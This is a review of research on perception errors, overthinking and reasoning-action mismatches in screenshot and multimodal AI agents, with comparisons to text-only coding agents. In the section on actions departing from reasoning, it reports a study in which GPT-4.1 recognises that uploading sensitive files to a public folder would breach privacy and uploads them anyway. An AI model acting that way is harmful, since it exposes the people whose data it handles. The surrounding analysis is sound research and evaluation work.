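The banner also stated the failure in words. Lyu and colleagues found that models correct a false belief more readily when the contrary evidence is text, and this may be one reason the new screenshot worked. The second screenshot of the maze had no such message and did not help. A fresh screenshot may help most when it shows something the model can read easily and did not expect. Even then, agents may ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of language-model agents in general, found that they acted on contradicting evidence in only 7 of the 68 failed runs that contained it.

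### What a sample of failures leaves out

An agent that corrects a wrong belief in time and acts on the correction will usually solve the puzzle, and the sample includes only failed attempts. This makes the 36 returns to a wrong belief less surprising.

The same models' 82 successful attempts roughly limit how much this matters. If none of them began with a wrong belief, the models ended with the right belief in 19 of 293 cases, or 6.5%. If all 82 began with one, the figure would be 101 of 375, or 27%. Either way, most of the wrong beliefs that could decide an attempt's outcome went uncorrected. The limit would be higher for Kimi K3 alone, which solves about a third of the puzzles. The count leaves out smaller misreadings that a model may have fixed within a failed attempt.

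Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved far more of the same puzzles at higher effort, so more reasoning can still help. Nobody has labelled the beliefs in those attempts, so it is unclear whether the extra thinking corrected early mistakes or prevented them.

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop software. They searched its reasoning for phrases that signal a change of course, such as "different approach" or "going in circles". These phrases appeared in 59 of the 71 failures, but also in 131 of the 290 successes.

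The agent succeeded in 69% of the runs with a phrase expressing doubt and 93% of the runs without one. Doubt was a sign of difficulty, but the agent usually finished the task anyway. Failed runs averaged 25.6 of these phrases, compared with 3.5 in successful runs. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, but they still had about three times as many phrases for the same length. Length alone does not explain the difference, although harder tasks might. Many of the phrases may also concern a click that had no effect rather than a misread screen.

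### What the strongest models get wrong

The study of wrong beliefs excludes the strongest models because their full reasoning is not public. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, Ding and colleagues instead labelled the cause of each of 380 failed attempts from all three seeds, leaving out 5 in which Gemini refused to continue. Claude Opus 5.5 was again the judge, but this time one author also labelled every failure independently. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.3% of the failures, and the table uses the human labels.

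| Cause | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 49 | 80 | 88 | 217 (57.1%) |
| Reasoning | 33 | 43 | 59 | 135 (35.5%) |
| Interaction | 15 | 7 | 6 | 28 (7.4%) |

The most common single cause was misjudging depth, with 152 failures. For example, a model asked to rank glasses by the water they held put the nearest one first because it looked largest. The reasoning errors were more varied and included imagining a fold incorrectly, mispredicting where something would move, and checking an easier condition than the task required. In one puzzle about where a rabbit could hide, a model chose large objects without checking whether there was space behind them.

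All 28 interaction failures came from skipping a frame or acting before the important one appeared, and none came from clicking in the wrong place. In the ScreenSpot results, by contrast, wrong coordinates accounted for almost all the losses from thinking. The models here are newer, and each ran with its official computer-use setup, so trouble with the coordinate format was less likely. The puzzles may also have larger targets than a dense toolbar, so misplaced clicks may still occur in other software.

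The judge had to choose the earliest error that decided the outcome and label it perception if it was a wrong reading of a screenshot, even if the model had read the same thing correctly before. The perception share therefore doesn't measure how often a model misread the screen at first glance. Under these rules, the chair and dog case would count as a depth error, although the model had overturned an earlier reading.

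Models still made perception errors when they could see the result of each move. These errors caused 85 of 129 failures (66%) in the closed-loop and planning puzzles, compared with 53% in the other groups. One model straightened a crooked photograph, looked at the result, judged it level and submitted it while it was still 3 degrees off. These percentages again come from a sample of failures, so they leave out successful attempts, where feedback may have fixed many misreadings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 85.3% of the closed-loop puzzles.

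Agents also misread ordinary screens, though perhaps less often than these puzzles, because depth matters much less in most software. In *MobiFlow* (2026), a test of phone agents in real apps, models often mistook the pale suggestion text in search boxes for text the user had typed and tried to clear it. They also sometimes made a wrong move that left the page unchanged, then carried on as if the next page had opened.

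### When the action departs from the reasoning

An agent's written reasoning helps diagnose a failure only if its action follows from that reasoning. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how screen agents fail, counts a failure as a grounding error only when the reasoning names the right target and the click misses it. If the reasoning names the wrong target, the error lies in perception or in the choice of action.

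Dong and colleagues measured mismatches of this kind in six versions of phone agents on three benchmarks of recorded sessions. To score the reasoning, they had another model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, infer an action from it, then compared the inferred action with the recorded one. An execution gap occurs when the reasoning is right but the action is wrong, and a reasoning gap occurs when the action is right but the reasoning is wrong.

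The table gives both as percentages of all steps, with execution gaps first. CAGUI consists of Chinese apps.

| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
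| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

On average, the agents took the wrong action on 30.8% of steps, and the reasoning was also wrong on about two-thirds of those. The rest were execution gaps, which averaged 10.4% of all steps, compared with 5.0% for reasoning gaps. Execution gaps are a large share of the wrong actions, but Dong and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that the main bottleneck is turning correct reasoning into an action.

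Some of the measured gaps may come from errors by the evaluator. Its accuracy against human labels ranged from 77% to 94%, after Dong and colleagues had discarded the cases on which the two annotators disagreed. The evaluator also receives the screenshot, so when an agent's reasoning is vague, it may infer the right action itself and count the agent's reasoning as correct. AgentCPM-GUI-8B was the best of the six agents on CAGUI, where most of the others had their largest execution gaps.

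The matching rule is also strict. In Dong and colleagues' example of a reasoning gap, an agent decides to click the back arrow at the top left of a news app but then presses the phone's Back button, which is the action in the recording. Either action would normally go back, so this mismatch is trivial.

They also compared three sizes of UI-TARS on AndroidControl and report that gaps shrink as models grow, but execution gaps remain above 10% even at 72 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists execution gaps of about 9% for the 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark. Larger models may well be more consistent, but these results don't make clear by how much.

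Two other studies find that agents' actions often don't match their reasoning. In one by Cai and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter agent's action matched its stated plan on 83.7% of the AndroidControl steps where rules could check this. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* used three models as judges on 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B and found a mismatch in about a quarter. The action was correct on 73.7% of the steps where it agreed with the reasoning and on 18.3% of the others. Difficulty may explain part of this difference, because a confusing screen can make an agent both inconsistent and wrong. A mismatch also doesn't mean the plan was right.

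The same work found evidence that reasoning can help an agent find the right action but also make it less consistent. It sampled 512 responses from each model at each of 3,438 steps. Reasoning helped on steps where the model without it often failed, but hurt on steps which that model reliably got right. The version without reasoning did better with a single try, while the reasoning version did better when at least one of eight tries had to be correct.

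Some mismatches occur without a misread screen or a badly aimed click. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a "thought-action disconnect" in agents that pursue a goal regardless of context. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 correctly reasons that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would violate privacy, and then uploads them.

### Logs of models playing Pokémon

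Public logs of models playing Pokémon follow an agent for much longer than most benchmarks do. The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a July 2026 run in which Claude Fable 5 played a Chinese version of *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots and its own notes. The model won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, with one screenshot and one decision per turn.

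In an earlier run, a small local model wrongly wrote in its notes that every direction of movement failed. It then relied on this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the author abandoned the run. The program showed the model its notes on every turn but discarded old screenshots every 20 turns, so the note remained after the screenshots it was based on were gone. The author later added an instruction to treat notes as guesses and test them again.

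Remembered experience may sometimes help an agent. Fable 5's instructions told it not to rely on what it knew about Pokémon games, but its log shows that at turn 78 it wrote down a plan to collect Oak's Parcel, an item the game did not give it until turn 219. This memory was correct and probably helped. The invented rule about stacked toys did harm because it was wrong for that puzzle and the model gave it more weight than what was on the screen.

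The logs are anecdotal evidence. The post reports one FireRed run and no comparable run with less thinking, so we can't tell whether thinking helped or hurt. Fable 5's reasoning also came back as summaries, which may omit when the model formed or changed a belief. Because the model already knew the game, a correct move is weak evidence that it read the screen correctly.

The author also ran Fable 5 on *Pokémon Crystal*, where it failed to get past one early route in 763 turns, including several restarts. The post attributes the difference to the model's less detailed memory of that game. This is plausible, but the route may instead have been harder to read or navigate.

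## Proposed mechanisms and measurements inside the model

Screenshot agents often keep a false belief after questioning it, and their written reasoning seldom explains why. Researchers have proposed at least four causes: the model stops using the image as its reasoning grows, it relies too heavily on what it has already written, it drifts into speculation, or its training never rewarded accurate reasoning. More than one of these causes could affect the same trace. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models answering questions about single images, because measuring attention requires access to a model's internals.

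### How image and text share attention

Before writing a new token, a language model scores every earlier token for relevance. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. It does this many times in parallel at every layer. Image and text tokens share the same total weight, so adding text can reduce the image's share even if every image token keeps the same score.

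Here is an invented example. A screenshot takes 880 tokens and the instruction 100, and each text token gets 20 times the weight of an image token. With n text tokens in total,

image's share = 880 / (880 + 20n)

The image gets 31% of the attention before any reasoning, 18% after 100 tokens of reasoning and 3.8% after 1,000.

The model can still attend to the control that matters when the screenshot's total share of attention is small. Suppose that after those 1,000 tokens, the two image tokens covering a button each get 500 times the weight of an ordinary image token. Together they receive 4.2% of the attention, more than the whole screenshot did before. The model can also use the image indirectly through its earlier text tokens, which carry information it drew from the image when it processed them.

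### Visual forgetting

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, make the most detailed case for visual forgetting. They cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models at successive points, much as Caldarella and colleagues did. Accuracy rose early, then levelled off or fell, ending more than 2 points below its peak on MMStar and on HallusionBench, a test built around misleading images.

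GPT-5 then sorted the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55.2% to perception and 33.1% to logic. Tian and colleagues report that stopping the reasoning earlier could have recovered 32.35%. They describe this figure in one place as a share of the perception errors and in another as most of them. It can be most of them only if it is a share of all errors, which would make it 59% of the perception errors. They acknowledge that the measure is loose, because an error counts as recoverable if cutting the reasoning at any earlier point gives the right answer.

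Late perception errors could have many causes, so Tian and colleagues also measured attention. For each token that Vision-R1 generated, they added up the attention weights on all the image tokens and averaged the total over the layers. The image's share of attention fell to almost nothing as the reasoning went on. However, the published curve covers at most 250 tokens from a single MathVerse problem, and spreading attention over a growing number of text tokens would by itself produce a similar fall.

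They then tried two ways to reverse the decline. The first showed the model the image again at four points in its reasoning, at a lower resolution and in a user message. The second inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back" into the model's own text. Attention to the image jumped each time. Showing the image again raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points, while the inserted sentences added only about 0.6 points on average in the results for two of the models.

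A large increase in attention produced only a small gain in accuracy, so Tian and colleagues go too far in concluding that forgetting is the fundamental cause of the problem. Showing the image again also does more than restore attention, because it interrupts the reasoning with a user's message. In the VisualSwap experiments, a user's request to check the image worked far better than the model's own "wait".

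Another of their tests is more convincing because it measures what the model can still report about the image. GPT-5 wrote 20 short claims about each image, half of them false, without seeing the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then had to label such claims true or false at different points in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the reasoning went on. The claims were unrelated to the question, so the model's earlier conclusions should not have favoured either answer.

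Another possible explanation is that an abrupt request to judge a claim confuses a model more after a long passage of reasoning. Asking the model at the same points in its reasoning to judge claims about the question's wording would test this.

When Tian and colleagues trained the model with a reward for judging these claims correctly, its accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout the reasoning. The image was evidently still usable late in a trace, but the original model had failed to use it. The reward for correct judgements also raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 51.6% to 56.0%, while a reward for paying more attention to the image raised it only to 51.8%. If low attention were the main problem, rewarding attention should have helped more.

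### Fewer second looks

Visual forgetting should also show up in what a model writes. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided reasoning traces into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark visual reflection, where the model rechecks its reading of the image ("Let me double-check the image"), and verbal reflection, where it rechecks a step in its argument. Verbal reflection rose until about the middle of the trace and then fell, while visual reflection declined from start to finish.

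The attention weights of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, one of the reasoning models examined, also shifted from the image towards the reasoning. But a competent solver might well show both patterns. Someone solving a geometry problem reads the diagram first, then calculates, and has less reason to look back at it once the numbers are on paper.

Counting phrases about rechecking the image is also a poor way to measure whether a model does so. In the image-swap experiments, models often generated such phrases and then gave the old answer.

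Jin and colleagues also covered crucial details of the images with mosaics. The models then wrote more reflections of both kinds but seldom declined to answer. They apparently detected that something was wrong with the image but did not act on it.

Another of their results suggests that some of the trouble starts before visual forgetting can occur. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn intermediate steps of mathematics and logic problems into separate questions. Some required reading the image, such as deciding whether two shapes were similar, and others required only calculation or text. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions. The separate questions didn't include the original problem's long reasoning, so visual forgetting can't easily account for this gap.

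### Reliance on the model's own text

Lyu and colleagues tested whether their planted false sentences mislead a model by drawing its attention away from the image. They fed recorded traces back through four of the models and measured attention at four middle layers over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence.

Reasoning traces that adopted the false claim gave the image at least 74% as much attention as traces that recovered. Each of the four models was tested on photographs, charts and rendered mathematics, and in nine of the 12 comparisons the difference was small enough to be chance. For photographs, InternVL3.5-8B gave the image 6.6% of its attention when it recovered and 4.9% when it adopted the claim, while MiMo-VL-7B gave it 8.1% and 8.6%.

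The models also kept attending to the relevant part of the image. On 159 photograph questions, Lyu and colleagues found that MiMo-VL-7B's attention was 3.9 times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the picture when the model adopted the false claim, and 3.8 times as dense when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the ratios were 1.5 and 3.1. Attention to the object may therefore help InternVL3.5-8B reject a false claim, but it doesn't seem to matter for MiMo-VL-7B.

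Directly strengthening attention to the image had little effect. Two methods of doing so changed recovery in these two models by −2.7 to +4.7 points. Adding a sentence that told the model to check the image raised attention, but the rise faded within about 30 tokens. The rise was much the same whether or not the model went on to correct itself.

Lyu and colleagues also tried to find out when a model accepts the false claim, using the logit lens, a method that converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the balance between the true and false answers at the last token of the false sentence did not distinguish cases where the model later recovered from cases where it later adopted the claim. Over the next 32 tokens, the balance distinguished them at every layer examined in InternVL3.5-8B, but only at the last few layers in MiMo-VL-7B.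 The outcome seems to develop as the model continues writing, although the method could miss information that the model encodes in another form.

A further test checked whether the model's internal state reflects that the sentence is false. A simple classifier using the internal state at the end of the sentence distinguished true sentences from false ones 74% to 83% of the time. But most of the false sentences substituted the word "blue", so the classifier could have done fairly well from the wording alone.

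These results fit the idea that a model treats its own sentence as a premise without checking it. But this can't be the full explanation, because the same models rejected the same false sentences much more often when the contrary evidence was text. The models also seem to have difficulty comparing a sentence with an image, even when they attend to both.

Reliance on earlier text also explains why models defend a misreading better than it explains why they abandon an earlier reading. A model that relied only on what it had written would have kept the chair and the dog. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) points out that several of these studies test whether a model uses the image when it looks again. In the chair and dog puzzle, the model did use the image, since it measured the backrest, but its new reading was wrong.

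### Can both explanations be right?

Lyu and colleagues' attention results contradict a simple version of visual forgetting, in which a model accepts a false claim because it has stopped attending to the image. Forgetting could still do harm later, because the measurements cover only the first 100 tokens after a sentence planted at the start, when little text has built up.

This difference in timing is smaller than it first appears, because Tian and colleagues' attention curve covers only 250 tokens. More importantly, Tian and colleagues compared early and late points in the same trace, whereas Lyu and colleagues compared traces that ended differently. Attention to the image could fall over time in every trace and still not determine which ones recover. The two groups also averaged over different layers.

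The explanations could work in sequence. A model might accept a misreading while it is still attending strongly to the image, then become less likely to revisit it as the text accumulates. VisualSwap is consistent with this but can't confirm it. When Shi and colleagues swapped the image, they had the model reprocess the entire conversation with the new one, so only the reasoning text still reflected the old image. Keeping more of that text dilutes attention to the image and leaves more false claims in place, so both explanations predict the drop in accuracy.

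Fan and colleagues' deletion experiment supports reliance on text over dilution as the main cause. If dilution were the main cause, deleting other text should have helped about as much as deleting the evidence, but it barely helped.

### Speculative passages

Neither explanation covers how a false statement first arises. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these statements to "divergent thinking", its term for passages in which a model follows associations instead of the evidence in the image. The invented rule about stacked toys, which Qwen3.8-Max justified by recalling similar puzzles, is probably an example.

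In one study, R1-Onevision-7B described pictures and answered questions about which objects were present. GPT-5 labelled each segment of the model's reasoning as divergent or normal, and three graduate students checked the labels. Divergent segments had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones. Hallucinations in the reasoning tended to reappear in the answer. The model gave the image less than 4% of its attention while writing the answer.

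The fivefold difference may be partly circular. A passage about an object that isn't in the picture looks speculative, so annotators may have labeled some passages divergent because they contained hallucinations.

Ma and colleagues also propose an automatic measure, visual entropy. They take the model's final internal state for each of the m image tokens and convert it into probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that image token i gives to the word y, then

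E(y) = −Σ pᵢ(y) log pᵢ(y) / log m

A word with a clear source in the image should get most of its support from a few image tokens and so have low entropy. With four tokens, support split 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives an entropy of 0.12, while an even split gives 1.

These values assume that the support for a word adds up to 1 across the image tokens, but the published formula leaves out the rescaling needed to ensure this. Without it, a word that no part of the image supports would have an entropy close to 0, when it should be high. Even after rescaling, words such as "because" might score high just for having no particular place in a picture. Ma and colleagues still report that high visual entropy reliably picked out the segments labelled divergent.

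They then used the measure to change what a model writes by multiplying the probability of each candidate word by e^(−αE), where α sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives results for PixelReasoner-7B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of picture descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the picture.

| Where the penalty applied | Hallucination rate | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
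| Nowhere | 22.0 | 62.6 |
| High-entropy steps only | 15.4 | 64.0 |
| Low-entropy steps only | 21.8 | 62.7 |
| All steps | 16.1 | 61.4 |

Applying the penalty only to high-entropy steps cut hallucinations by almost a third without hurting performance in mathematics. This is better evidence than the labels because it comes from changing the reasoning and measuring the result. But the comparison with low-entropy steps is little evidence, because the penalty grows with entropy and will rarely change the model's choice where its preferred word already has low entropy.

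Speculation explains how errors begin better than why they last. It also can't explain how a planted sentence misleads a model, since the researchers, rather than the model, supplied the falsehood.

### Rewards that ignore the reasoning

A model may also learn to write reasoning that has little to do with the image. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw this happen while training a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model to play the card game 24 points. The model sees four playing cards and an unfinished formula, writes its reasoning, and then adds a number or symbol to the formula. It earns 10 points for a formula that uses all four cards and equals 24, and loses 1 point for an illegal move or a wrong formula.

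All the rewards depend on the moves. As before, let x be what the model sees, z its reasoning and a its action. Training adjusts the quantity

λ log π(z | x) + log π(a | x, z)

where λ, set to 0.5 for this game, reduces the influence of the reasoning because it is much longer than the action. Training raises the quantity after a good result and lowers it after a bad one, but nothing in it checks whether z describes x correctly. If the model misreads the cards and happens to make a good move, training reinforces the misreading as well. If it reads them correctly and then makes an illegal move, training discourages the correct reading.

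Wei and colleagues call the result thought collapse. The reasoning quickly loses variety, and the model repeats the same template regardless of what is on the screen. In one game they print, the model lists seven different sets of cards in ten steps, although the cards in a game never change, and its last seven moves are all illegal. It seems to pick some of the sets to fit a solution, such as 10, 5, 7 and 8, for which it correctly notes that (10 − 8) × (5 + 7) = 24.

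A 13-billion-parameter model collapsed in much the same way, and doubling the training to 30,000 steps didn't help. There were also signs of collapse in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In one example, the model had to put a keychain in a safe, but it kept writing that the image offered no useful information and choosing to look around.

Rewarding only the outcome doesn't always cause collapse, which was rare in simpler games that take about five steps or fewer. In one of these, where the model moves a number up or down to reach a target, outcome rewards alone raised its success rate from 59.5% to 90.5%. Collapse may be more common in harder games because a model that almost never wins gets little information about which reasoning was good. In 24 points, the LLaVA model won only 3% of games before this training.

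To test whether the collapse came from a lack of reliable rewards for thinking, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o correct the model's reasoning at every step and trained the model to imitate the corrections while it continued to learn from rewards. This method, Guided Thought Reinforcement, prevented the collapse, and gradually withdrawing the corrections seemed to bring it back. *GTR-Turbo* (2025), which describes a cheaper successor, gives the same explanation for the collapse.

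However, GPT-4o could also call a program that finds winning formulas, and the model didn't improve without that program. The corrections therefore taught the model how to win as well as how to describe the cards. The experiment shows that supervising the reasoning can help, but not that inaccurate descriptions were the main problem.

Thought collapse is more extreme than most overthinking on screenshots. The chair and dog trace, by contrast, is detailed and responds closely to the image, even where it is wrong. A milder form of collapse may still affect current agents, because an outcome reward is the same for careful and careless readings of the screen that lead to the same click. Tian and colleagues suggest a related cause of visual forgetting. They think that training models on text-heavy data to predict each token from the ones before it teaches them to favour text over images.

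### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish visual forgetting from reliance on the model's own text by testing a model that reads a screenshot correctly. They could start its reasoning with either 50 or 2,000 tokens of neutral text that doesn't describe the screen. In half the runs, they would add a false sentence about one control, for example that a switch is on when it is off. They would then ask about that control and another that the text never mentioned.

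| Condition | Prediction of visual forgetting | Prediction of reliance on text |
|---|---|---|
| Long neutral text, no false sentence | More errors on both controls | Few errors on either |
| Short text, false sentence | Few errors on either | Errors on the switch only |
| Long text, false sentence | More errors on both controls | Errors on the switch only |

If both explanations are right, the false sentence should do the most harm after the long text, and answers about the second control should get worse too. Existing studies cover parts of this design, but neither of the two discussed here varied the amount of neutral text and the false claim together. Tian and colleagues' unrelated claims resemble the question about the second control, and their results favour the forgetting explanation. Lyu and colleagues' planted sentences resemble the short condition with a false sentence, and their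 results favour the explanation that the model relies on text.

If speculation causes the errors, replacing speculative passages in the reasoning with plain ones of the same length should prevent many of them. To test the training explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for outcomes and the other also for accurate statements about the screen. If the explanation is right, the second copy's reasoning should change more reliably when the screen does.

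Measuring attention alone wouldn't answer these questions. A high attention weight shows that a token's information was available to the next step, but not that it affected the answer. Averaging over layers can also hide a small part of the model that has most of the effect on the answer. A better test is to change the visual information and see whether the output changes.

*Visual Scaffolding* (2026) tested a model that inserts blocks of visual features into its reasoning. The researchers replaced the features in these blocks with features from other parts of the same image and left the original image in place. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 2.4% on a counting task and from 59.4% to 2.8% on a path-following task. The model clearly depended on the inserted blocks, even with the original image still available.

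A similar test could replace the image tokens for one button partway through a screenshot agent's reasoning. If the agent's later reasoning and final action stayed the same, it had probably stopped using those tokens, even if it still attended to them heavily.

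## Comparison with overthinking by text-only agents

Some proposed causes of overthinking, such as reliance on earlier text or training that rewards only outcomes, don't require an image. If these causes matter, text-only agents should have similar problems. Studies of such agents do find reasoning that leads to mistakes, but "overthinking" often means something different in those studies.

### Thinking instead of acting

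*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the founding study of overthinking in text-only agents. It tested 19 models on fixing real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from GitHub projects. The agents could edit files and run commands, and they received every result as text. The paper reports 4,018 runs in its abstract but 3,908 in its results section.

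They define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. Unlike harmful overthinking, this doesn't require the agent to have had the right answer at any point. A coding agent can overthink in Cuadron and colleagues' sense just by planning when it should run a test. They describe three patterns:

- In *analysis paralysis*, the agent plans at length and does little. One agent had to add an option for skipping checks to a program. It wrote about 20 planning steps, expressed confidence in the approach and ended the task.
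- In *rogue actions*, the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for results. Another agent, which had to register a component with the documentation tool Sphinx, edited a file and ran two commands in the same turn, before it knew whether the edit had worked.
- In *premature disengagement*, the agent stops because of what it predicts rather than what it has observed. A third agent received an error that a file did not exist, replied that it could not solve the problem without outside help, and quit.

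Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run, without knowing whether it had succeeded, and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. An agent that waits for the result of every action scores low, and one that ignores the environment scores high. The scoring instructions give a 0 to an agent that applies the same failed fix three times, as long as it waits for the result each time. The score measures whether an agent waits for feedback more than whether it learns from it. Qwen3.8-Max, which received a new screenshot of the maze and reported the same nonexistent passage, would probably get a low score.

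### What the score predicts

Models with higher average overthinking scores resolved fewer issues. Each additional point was associated with a resolution rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models (R² = 0.89) and 15.9 percentage points lower among other models (R² = 0.84). Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others.

These correlations are between model averages, so they may arise because weaker models both plan badly and fail more often. In the two model families that Cuadron and colleagues tested at several sizes, the smaller models tended to have higher overthinking scores. Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring itself, which counts giving up early as overthinking, and an agent that gives up early will almost always fail.

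The score doesn't measure how much a model thinks. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 and resolved 21.0% of the issues at low reasoning effort, compared with 2.43 and 29.1% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. So despite its title, this study gives no evidence that making a model think less would help.

The command format mattered more. When o1 at high effort used native function calling, a built-in format for issuing commands, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of the apparent overthinking may have been trouble with the command format, much as coordinate formats distorted the results on ScreenSpot. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's score on another benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

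Their best evidence for the score comes from repeated runs of the same model on the same issues. A single run of o1 at low effort succeeded about 21% of the time, but choosing the lower-scoring of two runs raised the success rate to 27.3%. Choosing one at random would have left the rate near 21%, so the score helps distinguish good runs from bad ones. This may be partly because runs in which the agent gave up tend to score higher.

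The check against human judgment is weak. Four experts scored 20 runs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the judge's. But this correlation compares only four models' average scores, and random rankings of four models would correlate at 0.8 or higher one time in six.

### When text agents think too much or too little

Later work describes how thinking can replace a needed action. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans and sends subtasks to others that search the web, run code or read files. They print three cases that the system solved without thinking but failed when the orchestrator thought first:

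- It worked out a calculation in its reasoning, never ran the code, and gave a confident wrong answer.
- It had a strong belief about part of a question, so it searched for confirmation of that belief instead of for the answer.
- It decided that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

The biased search is the closest text equivalent of a defended misreading, because the agent's belief determined what evidence it collected. Żywot and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but thinking produced a clear net gain. With Qwen3-8B in every role, letting the orchestrator think raised accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need tools, and from 20% to 55% on competition mathematics problems.

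The agent also acted less when it thought. Tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, and on the mathematics problems the agent stopped using tools. Choosing reasoning over action is therefore not a failure in itself. In another case, the orchestrator without thinking made 15 calls to a nonexistent video tool, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it noticed the problem and found the answer with one web search. Under Cuadron and colleagues' scoring rules, the 15 useless calls would count as good behaviour.

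Agents can also reason too little. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) used three small models to write an agent's final answers and had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in each attempt as excessive, insufficient or adequate. The table gives percentages of attempts on GAIA and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH-500 correct | Excessive | Insufficient | GAIA correct | Excessive | Insufficient |
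|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 38.2 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 71.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 92.4 | 89.4 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 35.2 | 62.4 |

On MATH-500, excessive reasoning was mostly wasteful rather than harmful, since Phi-4-reasoning thought too long on 89% of the problems and still got 92% right. Every attempt with insufficient reasoning ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. However, the models could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, and Phi-4-reasoning hit that limit on 164 of the 165 GAIA tasks, so the limit may have cut off many of the attempts that GPT-4.1 labeled insufficient. Qwen3.5-4B made all the decisions about tools, whichever model wrote the final answer, so it is unclear from this test whether longer thinking by the final model would have replaced action.

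### Where the first error enters

A screenshot agent can misread the screen before it starts reasoning about it. A coding agent doesn't have this problem because it receives the exact characters of any file it opens, though it can still be wrong about which file contains a bug.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, 316 with an image and 228 in text alone. A judge model attributed 73% of the wrong answers from 18 current models to visual perception, mostly to misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second judge put the share at 72%.

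To find out whether the image itself causes the difficulty, researchers have to present the same task as an image and as text. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four interactive puzzles, using ASCII characters to form the layout in the text version. GPT-5 did much better with text on most of the puzzles, often with three to four times the success rate. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. Two open-weight models struggled in both formats.

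Every model did better on one puzzle, which involves moving matchsticks to correct an equation, when it was shown as a picture rather than in ASCII. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ASCII version distorted the shapes of the digits. Text helps when it states the facts plainly, but a model still has to recognize the shapes in an ASCII drawing.

*LiveCraft* (2026) reports a similar test in an open-world game, with the controls held fixed. Adding a text readout of details such as the player's position, health and inventory to each screenshot raised the scores of all four systems by 2.3 to 17.4 points. Three of them scored even higher with text alone. The fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 38.4 with screenshots, 38.6 with text and 55.8 with both, so it evidently got useful information from the screenshots that the text lacked. The readout may also contain facts that are hard or impossible to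 see on the screen. If so, some of the improvement came from the extra information rather than the format.

Models can do worse with images because they reason too little, so lower accuracy on images isn't by itself evidence of overthinking. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared models' answers when they received the same text as ordinary tokens and as a picture. The models were much less likely to reason step by step about the picture, and the paper identifies this as the main cause of their lower accuracy.

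Legibility does not always explain the gap, either. *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter search agent its own history as images. Reinforcement learning made the agent better at using the history but not at reading it. Its accuracy on search questions rose from 14.0% to 40.1%, while its accuracy on questions about the history's contents fell from 82.8% to 78.2%.

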